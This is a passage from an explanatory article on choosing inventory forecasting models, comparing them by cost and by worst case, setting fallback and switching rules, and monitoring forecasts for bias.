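| Weights for accuracy | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |
| Weights for cost | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 135.9 |
| Weights for both | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 | 33.9 | 72.7 | 134.4 |

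On M5, the Poisson model was the most accurate of the four single models. It was also the cheapest of all the forecasts when the shortage cost was lowest, but when the shortage cost was highest, it cost 6% more than the combination tuned for cost. On spare parts, it was the least accurate of the four single models but the cheapest of them at $u = 19$.

Tuning the combination's weights for cost instead of accuracy cut costs on spare parts by 11% at a shortage cost of $u = 4$, but raised them by 2.5% at $u = 19$. At the higher shortage cost, the total depends on rare large orders, and the weights were chosen using only six months of data. Weights that suited those six months may have done badly in the next six. Tuning for both cost and accuracy always gave a total cost between the other two, which makes it a reasonable choice for a company with little demand history.

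A company can use costs to compare methods even if it is uncertain about $u$. When Wang and colleagues changed the shortage cost by up to 20% in either direction, the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same.

### Lowest expected cost or smallest worst case

Even with good cost estimates, a company has to decide whether savings on some products make up for losses on others. In the earlier five-product example, if every unit of error costs the same, model A has the lower expected cost, with 187 units of error against B's 201.

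A worst-case rule is based on the product where each model does worst relative to the alternative. For each product, the table divides each model's error by the better model's error.

| Product | A ÷ better model | B ÷ better model |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Bread | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Honey | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Candles | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Corkscrews | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Largest ratio | 2.25 | 1.50 |

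The rule picks B, whose error is never more than 1.5 times the better model's. If the shop applied the same rule to differences in units, it would pick A, because A's largest regret is 15 units (on honey) and B's is 40 (on milk). Before looking at the results, a company should therefore decide whether it wants to avoid large percentage errors or large losses.

Costs can also reverse the first choice. A's error is 48 units lower than B's on milk and bread, while B's is 34 units lower on the other three products. B therefore has the lower expected cost if each unit of error on those three products costs more than 1.41 times as much as on milk and bread. The choice also depends on how much of each model's error consists of shortages rather than surpluses. If the shop orders exactly what the model forecasts, with $u = 9$ and $o = 1$, and shortages make up half of A's error, B is cheaper when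 they make up less than about 46% of its own.

Minimising expected cost suits a supermarket or an online shop with thousands of products, known margins and small losses on each, because profits on some products can offset losses on others. A worst-case rule suits a hospital, a repair contractor or a factory, where one missing item can stop an operation or a production line and a surplus of other items does not help. The manufacturer's analyst applied this reasoning in choosing the model with higher forecasts to protect component supply. A worst-case rule also suits a small firm that one bad order could bankrupt, and a company with no usable cost estimates, since the ratio does not require any.

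A company with thousands of products can keep one odd series from deciding the choice by setting a limit and picking the model with the lowest expected cost among those that meet it. The limit could be failing on at most 5% of products, or a mean error on the worst 10% of products that is at most 1.2 times the baseline's. In the five-product example, the 5% limit rules out A.

### Options besides picking one model

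| Option | Main cost | Sensible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Different models for different groups | Maintaining and testing several models | The same model wins in a group in separate test periods |
| Combination | Running every model each time | The leading models are close, and their errors often differ in direction |
| Fallback to the baseline | Losing the model's gains where it works | The estimated probability of failure is above the break-even level |
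| Human review | Planners' time, and harmful small changes | Someone knows something the model does not, or the forecast breaks a limit |
| No automatic forecast | Someone must set the stock another way | The history says nothing useful about future demand |

Using A for milk and bread and B for the rest is worthwhile if avoiding 34 units of error each month saves more than a second model costs to run, and if the split still reduces error in later months. Hobor and colleagues found that tree-based models fitted to separate groups were the most accurate in their retail comparison. A cheaper option is to keep one model and vary the service target by product group. Zietsman and van Vuuren (2022), in *A generic framework for decision support in retail inventory management*, propose grouping products by their importance to the business and setting a target for each group.

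Averaging the forecasts of several models can improve stock performance as well as accuracy, as the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA did in the industry simulation. But the average depends on every model producing a forecast, so a company needs a rule for when one fails.

**Fallback to the baseline.** The break-even probability follows the same logic as the newsvendor rule. If a model gains $g$ over the baseline when it succeeds and loses $l$ when it fails, the company should use the baseline when the probability of failure exceeds

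$$\frac{g}{g+l}$$

For the riskier model in the earlier example of 20 similar products, $g$ is 0.24 times the baseline's error and $l$ is 1.00 times, so the threshold is 0.24/1.24, or about 20%. The observed failure share of 10% is below the threshold, which favours the model. But the true share could plausibly be as high as 32%, so a cautious company could reasonably choose the baseline.

The naive forecast is a useful benchmark but a poor fallback. It had by far the worst stock score in the simulation by Petropoulos and colleagues, partly because it changes with every month's demand and so makes orders fluctuate. Simple exponential smoothing ranked fourth and is a safer fallback.

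If a planner needs five minutes to review each product's forecast, reviewing 200 products takes almost 17 hours. That time is best spent on products where an error would be expensive and the planner has information that the model lacks, such as a large customer's plans. Planners can also remove past demand with a known cause that will not recur. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that small manual changes often make forecasts worse, except when they allow for extreme events. A company could therefore require a written reason and a minimum size for each change, then compare the accuracy of the changed forecasts with that of the originals.

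**No automatic forecast.** Sales history sometimes gives no warning of demand. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,587 M5 series, 5% of the total, that sold nothing for 56 days and then sold again in the test period. They considered these sales impossible to forecast from history alone. A company cannot know in advance which of its unsold products will sell again, so it has to stop automatic forecasts for any product that has gone long enough without a sale. It can then hold a fixed minimum stock, order only when a customer asks, or stop stocking the product. It should still record the resulting costs, because otherwise withholding difficult forecasts would make the model look better while hiding those costs.

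### The cost of switching

A long delivery time magnifies the effect that a change of model has on orders. As Petropoulos and colleagues show, when safety stock is constant, an order-up-to policy gives

$$\text{order} = \text{latest demand} + \text{change in forecast demand over the delivery time}$$

Suppose demand is steady at 100 units a month and delivery takes six months. The company switches from a model that forecasts 100 units a month to one that forecasts 110. Forecast demand over the six months rises from 600 to 660, so the next order rises from 100 to 160 units. If the company switches back a month later, the following order is 40 units, a quarter of the previous one, even though the two forecasts differ by only 10%.

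Van Belle and colleagues estimated the cost of such changes in a simulation. A seller could place an order three periods ahead and revise it twice, paying more for late additions and a penalty for cancellations. Two forecasters were equally accurate at every horizon, but one moved steadily toward actual demand from one side, while the other alternated between forecasting too much and too little. With the steady forecasts, the seller earned 0.8% to 1.2% more when profit margins were high and 2.1% to 3.5% more when they were low. When the seller waited and ordered only once, profits were the same with either forecaster. The researchers built the alternating errors into the example, so the percentages are only illustrations. They suggest that stability deserves most weight where a company revises orders it has already placed.

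A company should switch models only if it expects the savings to exceed the cost of switching. Suppose switching costs $300 in changed orders and staff time, and the new model appears to save $40 a month, or $480 over the 12 months until the next review. If half of that saving is luck, the company saves only $240 and loses $60 by switching. To reduce both the risk of a mistake and the jump in orders, the company can require the new model to keep outperforming the current one in new months of data, and then phase in its forecasts over several orders.

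### Monitoring the choice

The company has to keep running the baseline and the best rejected model to know whether its chosen model is still the best option. Each month it can compare their errors and simulated stock costs with those of the model in use, for the same products and service target. It should also check whether the service achieved meets the target. In the industry simulation, service fell short at every delivery time because the safety-stock formula assumed normally distributed errors.

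Bias needs a separate check, because forecasts that are consistently too low cause shortages even when the average error looks normal. A simple method is to add up each product's signed one-month-ahead errors. If the forecasts are unbiased and the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum after $n$ months has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. At each check, an alarm set at two standard deviations would flag about 455 of 10,000 products with unbiased forecasts, while one set at three would flag about 27, few enough for planners to examine.

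The stricter alarm is slow to detect bias in a single product. If monthly errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the model is 10 units too low every month, the sum takes 36 months to reach the limit. For a group of 20 products with the same bias and independent errors, the combined sum takes about two months. A company can therefore monitor bias by product group and reserve single-product alarms for large errors, repeated stockouts and forecasts outside preset limits. An alarm should start a new comparison of the current model with the baseline and the rejected model, because a shock that hurts every model is no reason to switch.
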